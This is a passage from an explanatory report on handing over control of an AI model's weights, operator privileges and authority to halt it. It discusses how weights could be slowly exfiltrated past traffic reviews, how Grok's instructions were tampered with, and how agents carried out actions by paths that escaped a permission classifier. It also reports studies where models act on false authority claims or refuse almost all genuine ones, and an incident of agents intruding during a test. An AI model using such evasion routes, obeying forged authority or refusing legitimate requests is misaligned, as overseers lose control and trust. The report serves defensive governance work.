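| Unencrypted test copy from January | None | Find the disk and wipe or destroy it |
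| Smaller version made for an experiment | None | Trace the job that made it, then destroy it |
| Copy on a former employee's disk at home | None | The employee's cooperation or a court order, if anyone knows about it |

Restarting a server removes the weights from its memory, but not from anywhere the old administrators may have copied them while it was running.

### What a departing holder can prove

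An engineer can easily prove that she has the weights. Someone sends her a random number, and she returns a hash of that number combined with the weights file, which she could not compute without the file. No similar test can prove that she doesn't have them, because she could give a wrong answer on purpose.

She can prove some narrower things, such as by handing over a disk and letting witnesses watch a shredder destroy it, or by showing that her account no longer works. If she only ever had encrypted copies, and the only key was in a module that never exported it, destroying the module makes all her copies useless, even those she has forgotten or hidden. This is the best form of deletion available and a strong reason to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the servers that use them.

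The developer should also ask the person giving up access to sign a statement that she has kept nothing. The statement gives the developer a basis for legal action if it is false, but it is not evidence of what is on her disks. Someone who might have kept a copy by accident will probably also search more thoroughly before signing.

IANA's destruction of two hardware security modules on 12 August 2026 shows how strong the evidence of destruction can be for a known device. IANA scheduled the work for an ordinary signing ceremony in El Segundo, California. It then published its usual records of the session and a certificate that the critical components of modules 5W and 6W had been destroyed, so an outsider can identify the devices and watch what happened.

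The certificate covers only two devices, so it doesn't show whether the root key still exists. IANA did not want to delete the key and kept using it in other modules. An AI developer could shred two disks just as carefully without knowing whether a third also held the weights. A list of modules and encrypted backups accounts for nearly every copy of the root key, but the hypothetical developer has had readable weights on ordinary disks since at least January, so a similar list could miss some copies.

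### Buying time with a slow connection

Since nobody can prove that every copy is gone, it is worth making new copies slow to remove. The time in seconds is

t = 8S / B,

where S is the size of the file in bytes and B is the speed of the connection in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives these times for the whole file and for a smaller version:

| Outbound limit | Whole file (1 terabyte) | Version a quarter of the size |
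|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

The last column matters because engineers can often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a technique called quantisation. The model loses some quality but remains useful, so a thief who quantises the weights before sending them out needs only a quarter of the transfer time. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic of all connections, or the thief can send part of the file over each one.

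A slow connection helps only if somebody examines the traffic. At 10 megabits per second, a thief who starts just after a weekly review will have sent about 76% of the full file by the next one. Daily reviews would reduce that to 11%. He could also use only a tenth of the limit and finish in about three months. To catch that, staff need to compare the total traffic with what the service should be sending. A million text answers a day, at 4 kilobytes each, average less than half a megabit per second, so a steady extra megabit would be noticeable.

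The same limit slows down the developer. If the control unit wanted the weights in a third data centre, it would have to wait nine days or ask for an exception, and an exception on the day of a transfer would give a thief a good opportunity to steal the weights. The simplest solution is to leave the weights in the two data centres that already have them and change only the keys, the policy and the administrators on 1 March.

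When a file does have to be moved, carrying it on a disk may be faster than sending it over a network. A courier who delivers 1 terabyte in an hour matches a connection of more than 2 gigabits per second.

### OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has made at least one such delivery, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on the United States' nuclear weapons. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that the model o3 was running there on a classified network.

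Neither account describes how the weights arrived, but Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* does. Joshua Keating, the journalist who wrote it, visited the laboratory in January 2026. He reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. He doesn't say who employed the guards.

Scientists at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories can use the model from their desktop computers, but it is much less clear who can change it. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. But the computers at Los Alamos have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI presumably cannot update or stop the model from its own offices.

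Several other facts that matter for a transfer are not public:

- whether OpenAI encrypted the files in the briefcases, and who had the key;
- who checked and signed for the weights on arrival;
- who may change the model's instructions and safeguards or install a new version;
- how many copies and backups the laboratory has made;
- who will delete them, and what evidence OpenAI will receive.

According to Keating, Venado moved to the secure network in August, after the weights had arrived. The laboratory says only that the move happened "earlier this year". If Keating is right, the group of people with access to the weights probably changed even though the file stayed where it was. He also reports that the laboratory's supercomputers now last about three to five years. Venado dates from 2024, so someone may have to decide what to do with its disks fairly soon.

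A nuclear weapons laboratory has good reasons for secrecy, and OpenAI and Los Alamos may well have settled all of this in private. But outsiders can learn little from the armed escort, because it protected the weights for perhaps a day and the laboratory may have them for years. A developer planning a similar delivery should send only encrypted files and release the key after the recipient confirms that the packages arrived intact, so that anyone who stole a briefcase could do little with its contents.

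### Accepting the weights

The control unit should check all the model's files before it signs for the weights. A changed configuration file or tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers) can alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights, so hashing only the weights file is not enough. A format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, uses one signature to cover a list of hashes for all the model's files. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and NVIDIA uses the format to sign model versions.

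A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed these files, but not that the model is safe. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely use cryptography to tie claims about training data, build environments and security scans to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks such evidence before a model enters a trusted environment. For the hypothetical developer, the most important evidence is the safety evaluators' signature on the version they tested.

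The control unit also has to check which version is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a method in which a server hashes the base model and its adapter (a small set of additional weights) once at start-up. The server then refers to this hash in the signed evidence for each answer. Anyone who knows the expected hash can detect a different model.

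Fine-tuned and quantised versions of a model keep most of its abilities but have different hashes, so searching the disks for the original's hash will not find them. Sharif's individual proposal to the internet's main standards body covers signatures for both full-precision and quantised weights. It cites research with an 88.7% success rate at planting malicious weights in quantised models that still passed standard security checks. A signature on the original is therefore no reason to trust a version made from it.

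The control unit could use this checklist:

| Item | What the control unit does | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Hashes every file on a machine the operations group does not administer | All hashes match the signed list |
| Signature | Verifies the list with a public key it obtained separately | The signature is valid and the signer had authority to approve the model |
| Version | Compares the hash on running servers with the one the evaluators signed | They match at both sites |
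| Copies | Compares the register of copies with disks, cloud storage and transfer logs since launch | Every copy has a named holder or a record of its destruction |
| Backups | Restores one backup at each site with the new key, then tries the old keys | The new key works and the old ones fail |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | Lists every job that read the weights and traces what it produced | Each derivative has an owner, a hash and a key, or a record of its destruction |

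The hypothetical developer will probably fail the check on copies. Suppose the logs show that someone read the whole January test copy on 20 January, and nobody can explain why. Refusing the transfer would only leave the weights with the group that lost track of them. The control unit should accept the weights, record the unexplained read and plan as if a readable copy exists outside its control.

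## Handing over operator privileges

The control unit has accepted the weights, but it can't run the model from day to day without the operator privileges. The operations group has spread these over many files, accounts and settings. Before noon on 1 March, the hypothetical developer should list them:

| Item | What the control unit should receive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The complete text the model receives, including parts that other programs add | An old instruction survives in a file nobody checked |
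| Safeguard settings | Every filter's setting, and every exception with a reason and an end date | A favour to one customer becomes permanent |
| Model version | The right to choose which approved release runs | Somebody goes back to a release with weaker safeguards |
| Tool credentials | New logins for every tool | The old group keeps a copy of the old ones |
| Spending limits | One limit per agent, whoever is in charge | The two groups' limits add up |
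| Logs | The whole history, which nobody can delete | The old group removes evidence of its mistakes |
| Pending approvals | All unanswered requests and unused approvals | An old approval authorises something the new group has never seen |

Spending limits are easy to get wrong while the outgoing and incoming groups both have access. If each group's accounts can spend $20,000 a day on computing and both groups work on 1 March, the combined limit that day is $40,000.

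The system instructions need the most care. They are only a few pages of text, but a single edit changes the model's behaviour for every customer.

### Three bad changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, had three public failures with its instructions in 2025. In February, users noticed that Grok had orders to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, told them that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed it. xAI reverted the change once users complained, and Babuschkin thought that the system was working as it should. That was generous, because strangers on the internet had done the second approver's job.

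In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. VentureBeat reproduced xAI's explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but the person got around it. By the next day xAI had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised three controls:

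- It would publish Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the employee or explain how he or she had avoided the review. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its maker's internal affairs is not evidence.

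The third failure came less than two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the remarks to an update to code that Grok depended on, which had brought back some discarded instructions. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that one instruction xAI blamed was missing from its published history of instructions. xAI was publishing them by hand, and he recommended automating this. By November 2025, xAI's published instructions covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and the text xAI adds for business customers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

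In February and May, one person could change what a widely used chatbot told the public because there was no effective second approver. The damage is hard to quantify, and xAI's May statement doesn't give the number of replies affected. The July failure was different because xAI did not describe that update as unauthorised. An approver who read only the main instruction file would probably have seen nothing wrong.

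Mandatory review is the only one of the three promised controls that can stop a bad change before users see it. It should apply to the finished text that the model receives, after every program has added its part. The hypothetical developer could have its servers hash this text, excluding customers' own data, and refuse to load it unless two members of the control unit have signed the hash. Making an emergency edit at night would then require the minor inconvenience of waking a colleague.

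Monitoring needs testing too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that AI agents built for an operator with no formal software engineering training. The agents could propose changes, but only she could release them, and file permissions kept the agents away from production data. Her monitors were less reliable than these controls. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so it didn't count missing checks. Another monitor classified a long job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

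The operator learned to test each check by deliberately recreating a failure and confirming that the check caught it. Her account covers only one platform, and she helped create the process she described, but her method takes little effort. Before 1 March, the control unit could change one instruction on a spare server and see whether anyone gets an alarm.

### An approval for one exact action

Pending approvals are harder to hand over than settings because an approval means different things in different systems. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, compared the documentation of several agent products. In DeepSeek's agent software, an approval can cover a single use of a tool. In OpenAI's Codex, it can cover a whole category of commands for the rest of a session. In Amazon's AgentCore, it comes from an automated policy and doesn't require a person's agreement. If an organisation copied the word "approved"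 from one of these systems to another, an approval for one order could end up covering a hundred.

HGC stands for Host Governance Contract, a proposed agreement for organisations that switch from one provider of AI agents to another. It separates the agent software, which plans the work, from a host that the organisation controls. The agent proposes actions. The host decides which of them may happen, sends them and records what it knows about the results. Majid illustrates this with a purchase:

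1. A purchasing officer starts a task, and agent A prepares an order that needs a manager's approval.
2. The manager approves it, but the agent then changes the delivery address. The host treats this as a new version, so the approval no longer applies.
3. After a fresh approval, the host sends the order. The connection fails before any reply arrives.
4. The organisation switches to agent B. The host prevents agent A from sending anything more, and decides separately which data B's provider may see.
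5. Agent B proposes the same purchase under a new number. The host holds it back.
6. A search of the purchasing system finds the original order. The host records this and drops the duplicate.
7. Agent B continues with other work. A genuinely separate order would need its own decision.

An approval must cover only the exact action that was approved. In step 2, the address changes, and a manager who approved sending 50 laptops to the office has not approved sending them to somebody's home. The host therefore gives each attempt a key, k = (r, a, v), which identifies the run, the action and the version. Any important change to the content creates a new version, which needs a new decision.

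Agent B has to inherit the unresolved order in step 5 because a missing reply doesn't prove that the order failed, and B has no memory of sending it. The host may send the request only once for each key, and it permanently uses up that permission just before sending. If the result is unclear, the host blocks anything that might repeat the action or depend on it. By default, it blocks every action it controls in that run until evidence settles the result or an authorised person makes a recorded exception.

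Majid has not yet built or measured the system. He proposes 13 tests, including crashing the host just before and just after it sends a request, altering an attachment after approval, and replacing the agent while a result is missing. He also acknowledges the design's limits. It covers only actions that pass through the host, so an agent with a private login can bypass it. The receiving system might process one request twice, and two unrelated runs might place the same order. If the host crashes after using up the right but before sending, the action is not carried out. Blocking a whole run can also delay work unrelated to the missing reply.

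The hypothetical developer's situation is almost the reverse of Majid's, because on 1 March its agents stay the same while new people take over the host. Majid's safety argument assumes that nobody can secretly alter the host's records, but the operations group has run the host since launch. The developer should therefore start sending hashes of those records to its log witnesses several weeks before the handover. This would expose any later attempt to rewrite the list of approvals, though it would not correct earlier falsehoods.

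### Agents that are working at noon

Suppose that one of the developer's agents is moving a customer's 10,000 accounts to a new database in 50 batches of 200. Shortly before noon, the new database has confirmed 30 batches, and no reply has arrived for batch 31. The handover could go like this:

1. **From 11:00:** The host starts no task that is likely to run past noon.
2. **At 11:45:** Each agent pauses at the next point where the customer's data is consistent, and the host saves a record of what the agent has changed.
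3. **At noon:** The host rejects the operations group's credentials and cancels its unused approvals.
4. **After noon:** The control unit looks for batch 31 in the new database. If all 200 accounts are there, it issues a new credential for the 19 remaining batches. If only 80 are there, a person decides what to do.

An agent that simply sent batch 31 again might create duplicates or overwrite changes that the customer's staff had made in the meantime.

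The new credential is limited to a fixed number of changes because agents work too fast for an expiry time to be a good limit. If an agent makes v changes a second and its old login works for another T seconds, it can make up to v × T changes that the new group never authorised. At two changes a second, a login with ten minutes left allows 1,200. A limit on the number of changes holds however fast the agent is. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites work by Parakhin in which counting actions cut unauthorised operations 120-fold compared with expiry times. The count has to be kept in one place, since two machines that each allow 19 changes would allow 38 between them.

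New credentials do not remove the old group's influence from an agent that is already running. The agent's working text still contains the instructions it received earlier, so replacing the system instructions on the server may affect only new conversations. The control unit should end the old session and start a fresh one from the host's record. It should also read any notes that agents have saved for later sessions, because these are effectively part of the system instructions and an outgoing employee could leave an order in them. In the healthcare case, agents reread a rulebook and a set of stored lessons every time they started, and the operator had to approve each lesson first.

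### Proposed, approved and converged

Shortly after a handover, the outgoing and incoming operators may disagree in good faith about who controls a particular tool. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an architecture for registering AI agents and tools so that other organisations can find them and check who controls them. To transfer ownership, the old controller must authorise the change and the new controller must confirm it. The transfer takes effect only after the registry's central platform or a governance process has verified it, and until then the old controller's signature remains valid. Registering the same agent again under the same identifier does not prove a transfer.

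Xu separates three stages of a transfer that people easily confuse. A transfer is *proposed* when someone asks for it, *approved* when the required parties have agreed and the check has succeeded, and *converged* when the search services that rely on the registry have caught up. At the hypothetical developer, the transfer might be proposed on 15 February and approved on 26 February, to take effect on 1 March. It converges only when every server and tool, including customers' tools, rejects the operations group's logins. Xu warns against checking this by comparing totals, because a service can hold the right number of entries and still show an old one. The control unit should instead try an old login at every tool.

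The requirement that the new controller confirm the transfer is recent. The *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), published in June, let the current controller name a successor without a separate signature from that successor. This is simpler, but a typing error could transfer an agent to a key that nobody holds. The November rule is better because the new controller must sign, which shows that it has a working key and knows it is now responsible.

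Xu presents the rule as a design requirement wherever the current software has no complete interface for transfers, so there are no results for it yet. In a related benchmark on one local installation, the central platform accepted 5,000 new entries in about 16 seconds, but the search service took about 24 seconds to list them all. Even in a small system, then, several seconds can pass between a change being approved and taking effect throughout the system, and an agent can take many actions in that time. The rule also depends on the old controller's cooperation, so it would not help to remove a hostile one.

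### Whether a model can recognise its operator

*Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Grok falsely accused Musk in August 2026 and then blamed prompt injection, which means planting text that a model will treat as an instruction. Grok's explanation is weak evidence, but prompt injection is a real problem for transfers of control because a message such as "The control unit took over at noon" looks the same to a model whether a custodian or an impostor wrote it.

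*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to claims of authority. In a typical task, a model receives a message that somebody has approved a $100 expense claim, and it can request the payment, seek confirmation or do nothing. Each task has two versions with identical text, but the approval is real in only one. The model cannot tell them apart, so comparing them shows how far it relies on what it reads.

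The researchers keep three questions separate: who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action, and who can carry it out. For authorisation, they calculate the smallest number of signers who could together produce valid proof of a false claim:

κ = min |Q|, taken over every group Q that the rules allow to authorise the action.

κ is 1 with a single signer and 2 with a two-of-three rule. It is 3 for the hypothetical developer's urgent fixes, which any three of the seven custodians can sign. This assumes that no single person, such as the identity administrator, can take over several custodians' credentials.

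In one experiment with 48 tasks, the proof was invalid and a separate program checked it before acting:

| Model | Requested the action anyway | Program carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected because the program rejects invalid proofs by design. Without the program, two of the four models would have made more than half of these payments.

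A higher signature threshold makes a false proof harder to build, but it doesn't ensure that a model will enforce the threshold. In another experiment, too few signers were corrupt to produce a valid proof of a false claim, yet in several such cases Nemotron still requested the action 40% to 50% of the time. Claude made the opposite mistake, acting on only 0.8% of true claims under a two-of-three rule. An organisation that relied on Claude to check signatures would have been safe from impostors, but Claude would have failed to act on almost all requests from its lawful managers.

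Signs of authority also did not help the models tell true claims from false ones. When a message included an authenticated delegation of authority, Claude acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and the increase for true claims was about the same. Nemotron acted on 83.3% of claims, true or false, when the message included formatted data that conferred no authority.

The tasks were artificial, and not every model took part in every experiment. Llama respected the threshold perfectly in one experiment, but it was the only model to pass an entry test that partly required the expected behaviour. The researchers also had to discard an experiment that would have tested the whole chain. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often real agents fail. A much safer conclusion is that models differ widely and that a buyer can't assume any particular one will recognise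 a valid authorisation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe whom their models should obey. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names Anthropic, the operators who build services on Claude, and users as sources of authority. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though the order is not a strict ranking. It should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be careful. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, has a more formal chain of command, from fixed rules through system messages and developers to users. It gives web pages, files and tool outputs no authority by default.

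Under both documents, a model judges authority largely by the channel an instruction arrives through. This is a sensible defence against a stranger who plants commands in a web page, but it gives little protection against somebody who can write to the operator's channel, as the xAI employee could in May 2025. If an engineer from the operations group kept that access after noon, the model would have good reason to treat her as its operator.

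The documents differ more on what a model should do when its overseers are no longer legitimate. Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. It still should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself or resist shutdown. OpenAI's document rules out evading shutdown as a goal in itself, but those versions of it seem to have no comparable instruction for a stolen model.

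Anthropic's rule is a useful addition, because a model that refuses to work is worth less to a thief. But a competent thief would give the model no evidence of the theft, and anyone with the weights can try to train the rule away. The rule could also stop a properly run model from working. An impostor might convince the model that its operators are illegitimate, and an abrupt change of instructions at noon on 1 March could look like a takeover. The control unit should test its new instructions on a spare server in February to see whether the model keeps working.

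### What has to be enforced outside the model

A model's judgement can serve as an extra safeguard, but the transfer should not depend on it. Other software, which the model cannot change, should enforce at least these rules:

- Servers load system instructions and safeguard settings only with two valid signatures from the control unit.
- Tools accept only credentials that the control unit has issued, and reject the operations group's from noon.
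- The host compares each action with the exact version that somebody approved, and holds back anything that might repeat an unresolved one.
- The host enforces spending limits and keeps the logs where neither the model nor its operators can edit them.

These checks have to cover every route to an action. Tallam cites an evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous cases to test the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached its classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

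Even complete checks would accept a false claim that had enough valid signatures. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a false claim passed whenever the required number of signers were corrupt. For a large payment or a deletion, the host should also check the facts independently, for example by finding the original expense claim in the accounts.

A tool check would not have prevented the harm from Grok in 2025, because the harm was in the text of its replies and involved no payment or deletion that the check could block. Approving a chatbot's instructions is the main external control over what it says, so the hypothetical developer should not let anyone waive the second signature on those instructions, even in an emergency.

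## Handing over the authority to stop the system

The hypothetical developer can require two signatures for every change to its model's instructions, because the old instructions keep working while it waits for the second signature. Stopping the model is more urgent. If an agent is deleting a customer's files, more are lost every minute, so a two-signature rule that prevents misuse can also delay a halt too long.

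Suppose that five duty managers in the control unit can stop the model. Each answers an emergency call in time with probability 80%. Each also has a 1% chance per year of ordering a wrongful stop, whether by mistake, out of malice or because a thief has the manager's login. The formula for custodians gives these results:

| Managers needed | A needed halt succeeds | A wrongful stop occurs within a year |
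|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% | 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | about 0.001% |

If stopping the system requires three managers, a wrongful stop is about 5,000 times less likely, but a needed stop fails about once in 17 attempts instead of once in 3,125.

The better rule depends on how often the developer needs a halt and how much harm each mistake does. With one emergency a year, letting any manager act alone avoids 0.058 failed halts a year and adds 0.049 wrongful stops, so it is the better rule if a failed halt does at least 0.85 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. With one emergency a decade, a failed halt would have to do at least 8.5 times as much harm. That threshold is still low, because customers can recover from an hour's outage but may never get their files back.

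The table, which makes two of five look like a good compromise, doesn't show how long people take to answer. If each manager takes ten minutes on average and, until they answer, is equally likely to do so in any given minute, the first of the five answers after an average of two minutes, the second after four and a half, and the third after nearly eight. An agent that deletes two files a second would delete about 240 files before the first manager answers and about 940 before the third.

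### One person to halt, three to restart

The developer can set different thresholds for halting and restarting the model. A late restart usually costs money, while a premature one can repeat the harm, so the common compromise is to let any one manager halt the model but to require a quorum, here three of the five, to restart it.

This keeps the 99.97% chance of a successful halt, and an unauthorised restart needs three corrupt managers. The drawback is a wrongful stop about once in 20 years. If the first round of calls doesn't reach three managers, a second round an hour later raises the chance of success to 99.7%, provided the two rounds are independent. A two-hour wrongful stop once in 20 years averages six minutes of downtime a year, which most services can tolerate.

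The weakest assumption is that a manager who is able to stop the model will do so. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, but perhaps each expected somebody else to do it. The developer should name one manager per shift whose duty is to halt the model, with the other four as backups.

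The compromise also fails if something else can restart the model. The overnight agent from the February inventory restarts failed servers, and a halted server looks much like a failed one. A halt must therefore lock every server so that it cannot load the model until it receives a restart order with three valid signatures.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced a similar conflict for more than 70 years. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) calls it the always/never dilemma. The United States wants to be certain that it can always carry out a strike the president orders, even after a devastating attack, and that nobody ever sets off a weapon by accident or without authority.

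Measures that help with one aim can harm the other. If local commanders receive authority in advance, an enemy can't disable the arsenal by striking first, but a confused officer might use a weapon without orders. Feaver sees no single best solution, because the right balance shifts with technology and politics.

The "never" side has numerical targets. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The department separates reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. One component, the weaklink, is designed to break early in a fire or crash so that the weapon can no longer detonate.

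Control over Minuteman missiles is divided so that a single crew can neither launch a missile nor veto a launch. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes launch switches placed 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both keys. A launch also needed a second vote from another launch centre or an aircraft. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese for the US Air Force, adds that several centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

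An AI developer can set different thresholds for halting a model and restarting it, because the main requirement is that a halt always works and that an unauthorised restart never happens. This makes the problem easier in one respect than controlling a missile, where the same act must always work and never happen wrongly.

Feaver's "paradox of control" is that tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that the commanders don't know about or understand. The paradox applies just as much to a developer. If engineers have to wake three managers after every false alarm, some will probably keep a private way to restart the model. A lighter rule for small halts, such as two signatures to restart a single agent, would give them less reason to do so.

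### Saboteurs and hospitals

The first objection to a one-person halt is sabotage. An extortionist with one stolen login could take the service down on its busiest day, and an attacker could stop a model that defends a company's network just before breaking in. The 1% estimate may also be too low for an important service, which attracts more sabotage attempts. At 5% per manager, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop rises to 23%.

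A saboteur could also halt the model again after every restart. The quorum that approves a restart should therefore be able to suspend the login that caused the halt, much as several missile centres can overrule one. The remaining four managers could still stop the model 99.8% of the time. But a quorum could misuse this power to silence a manager who has noticed a real danger, so any suspension should end after a day unless someone outside the control unit extends it, and the outside trustees should hear of it at once.

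The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose a hospital uses the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. If a manager stops the system at three in the morning, the hospital loses a check its staff may rely on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about what happens to businesses if the government orders a developer to shut down a model they depend on.

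Exempting the hospital would be a mistake, because a fault in the model could harm patients too, and an intruder would try to get in through the exempt account. The developer could instead keep a simpler service ready, such as an older model that checks prescriptions but has no tools. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends explicit limits on what such a reduced mode may do, so that nobody treats it as normal operation with slightly worse performance. The hospital also needs a method that works without AI, and its staff need to practise it.

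If a customer has no fallback yet, it may be justified to require two of the five managers to agree before cutting off only that customer. This exception lowers the chance of a successful halt to 99.3% and should end once the fallback works.

### The halt protocol

The hypothetical developer could write the procedure on one page:

1. **Choose the scope.** The manager can stop one agent, one customer's service, one data centre or everything. If it isn't clear how far the problem extends, she chooses the wider option.
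2. **Halt.** She acts alone and doesn't have to give a reason first. The servers lock, and both data centres must confirm.
3. **Deal with actions in progress.** Harmful actions end immediately. Others may finish their current step if breaking off would leave a customer's data in a worse state.
4. **Tell people.** The other four managers and affected customers receive an automatic message, and critical customers switch to their fallback.
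5. **Preserve the evidence.** Nobody deletes logs or reinstalls a server before investigators have copied what they need.
6. **Approve a restart.** Three managers sign a statement of the cause, the repair and what may start again.
7. **Restart in stages.** The model first serves a small share of customers at one site, and any manager can halt it again.

The third step needs the most preparation. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work. It notes that a stop button's value depends partly on whether the agent aborts at once or finishes its step, and on how people can safely undo what it has just done. The developer has to settle both points for each tool in advance, because a manager who needs to stop the system during the night won't have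 time.

It should also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. A manager who expects to lose her job over a false alarm will hesitate to stop the system, so the 80% in the calculation will be too high.

### Who signs for a restart

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a record for restarts after persistent halts, called the Accountability Proof Block. In a persistent halt, monitoring software has stopped an agent because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline, and the problem has lasted longer than a set period. The system isn't allowed to change its own baseline, so a person has to decide what happens next.

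The system first compiles the evidence, which includes the time, the cause, a measure of the drift, a unique event number and hashes of the baseline and the activity record. A person then adds a name, a decision, the reasons and the scope, and signs everything with a private key. Only people on a register can sign, and the system can read the register but not alter it. They have three options:

- RESUME allows one resumption within the stated scope.
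- DENY permanently bars the action in question.
- RECALIBRATE changes the baseline, and is also the only way to change the register.

The last rule matters in a transfer because somebody on the old register has to sign in the new managers. A hostile group could refuse, so the developer should register the new managers while relations are still good.

In the k-of-n version, at least k different people must sign the same evidence and decision. Fernandez ran 2,000 attempts in which an attacker had one genuine key and needed two signatures. The attacker forged the second signature in half of them and tried to count the same signer twice in the rest, and the software rejected every attempt.

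A larger test simulated 3,812 halts. Recovery software resolved 2,012 of them, and the other 1,800 all ended with a signed block. However, a program with fixed rules made the "human" decisions, and under the default settings it chose RESUME all 1,800 times. The test therefore does not show whether a tired manager would read the evidence before signing.

The software accepted the same approval 1,000 times when it didn't check the event number, and only once when it did. Without the check, an old approval could have undone a new halt. The software also rejected evidence more than five minutes old. For the hypothetical developer, this means three managers who need an hour to assemble would have to request new evidence before signing, which is sensible anyway because the situation may have changed.

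Fernandez concedes that the block is "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". Anyone on the register can validly sign a malicious restart. The signer can't deny it afterwards, but the model will already be running. Requiring more signatures means more people have to collude, but the block still doesn't establish whether they were entitled to make that decision. The developer's servers have to check separately who may approve which kind of restart.

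### Who can stop a frontier model today

A developer can stop a model on its own machines, and a cloud provider can stop it on the machines it rents out, but neither can necessarily stop it everywhere. A board of directors can order a halt and dismiss a chief executive who refuses, but it depends on staff to carry out the order.

Company frameworks deal mostly with whether to release a model. In 2024, OpenAI said its board's safety committee could delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy went further, calling for procedures and exercises for emergencies that require restricting access to a deployed model. Neither statement specified who on duty could stop a running system or how many people must approve a restart.

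Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that prompted the order. A narrower stop would have spared most users nearly three weeks of disruption, which is a good argument for designing halt procedures with several scopes.

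Sometimes an outsider stops a system's harmful actions before its developer does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim in that position can protect its own machines but can't halt the agents, so a developer should publish an emergency number that reaches someone who can.

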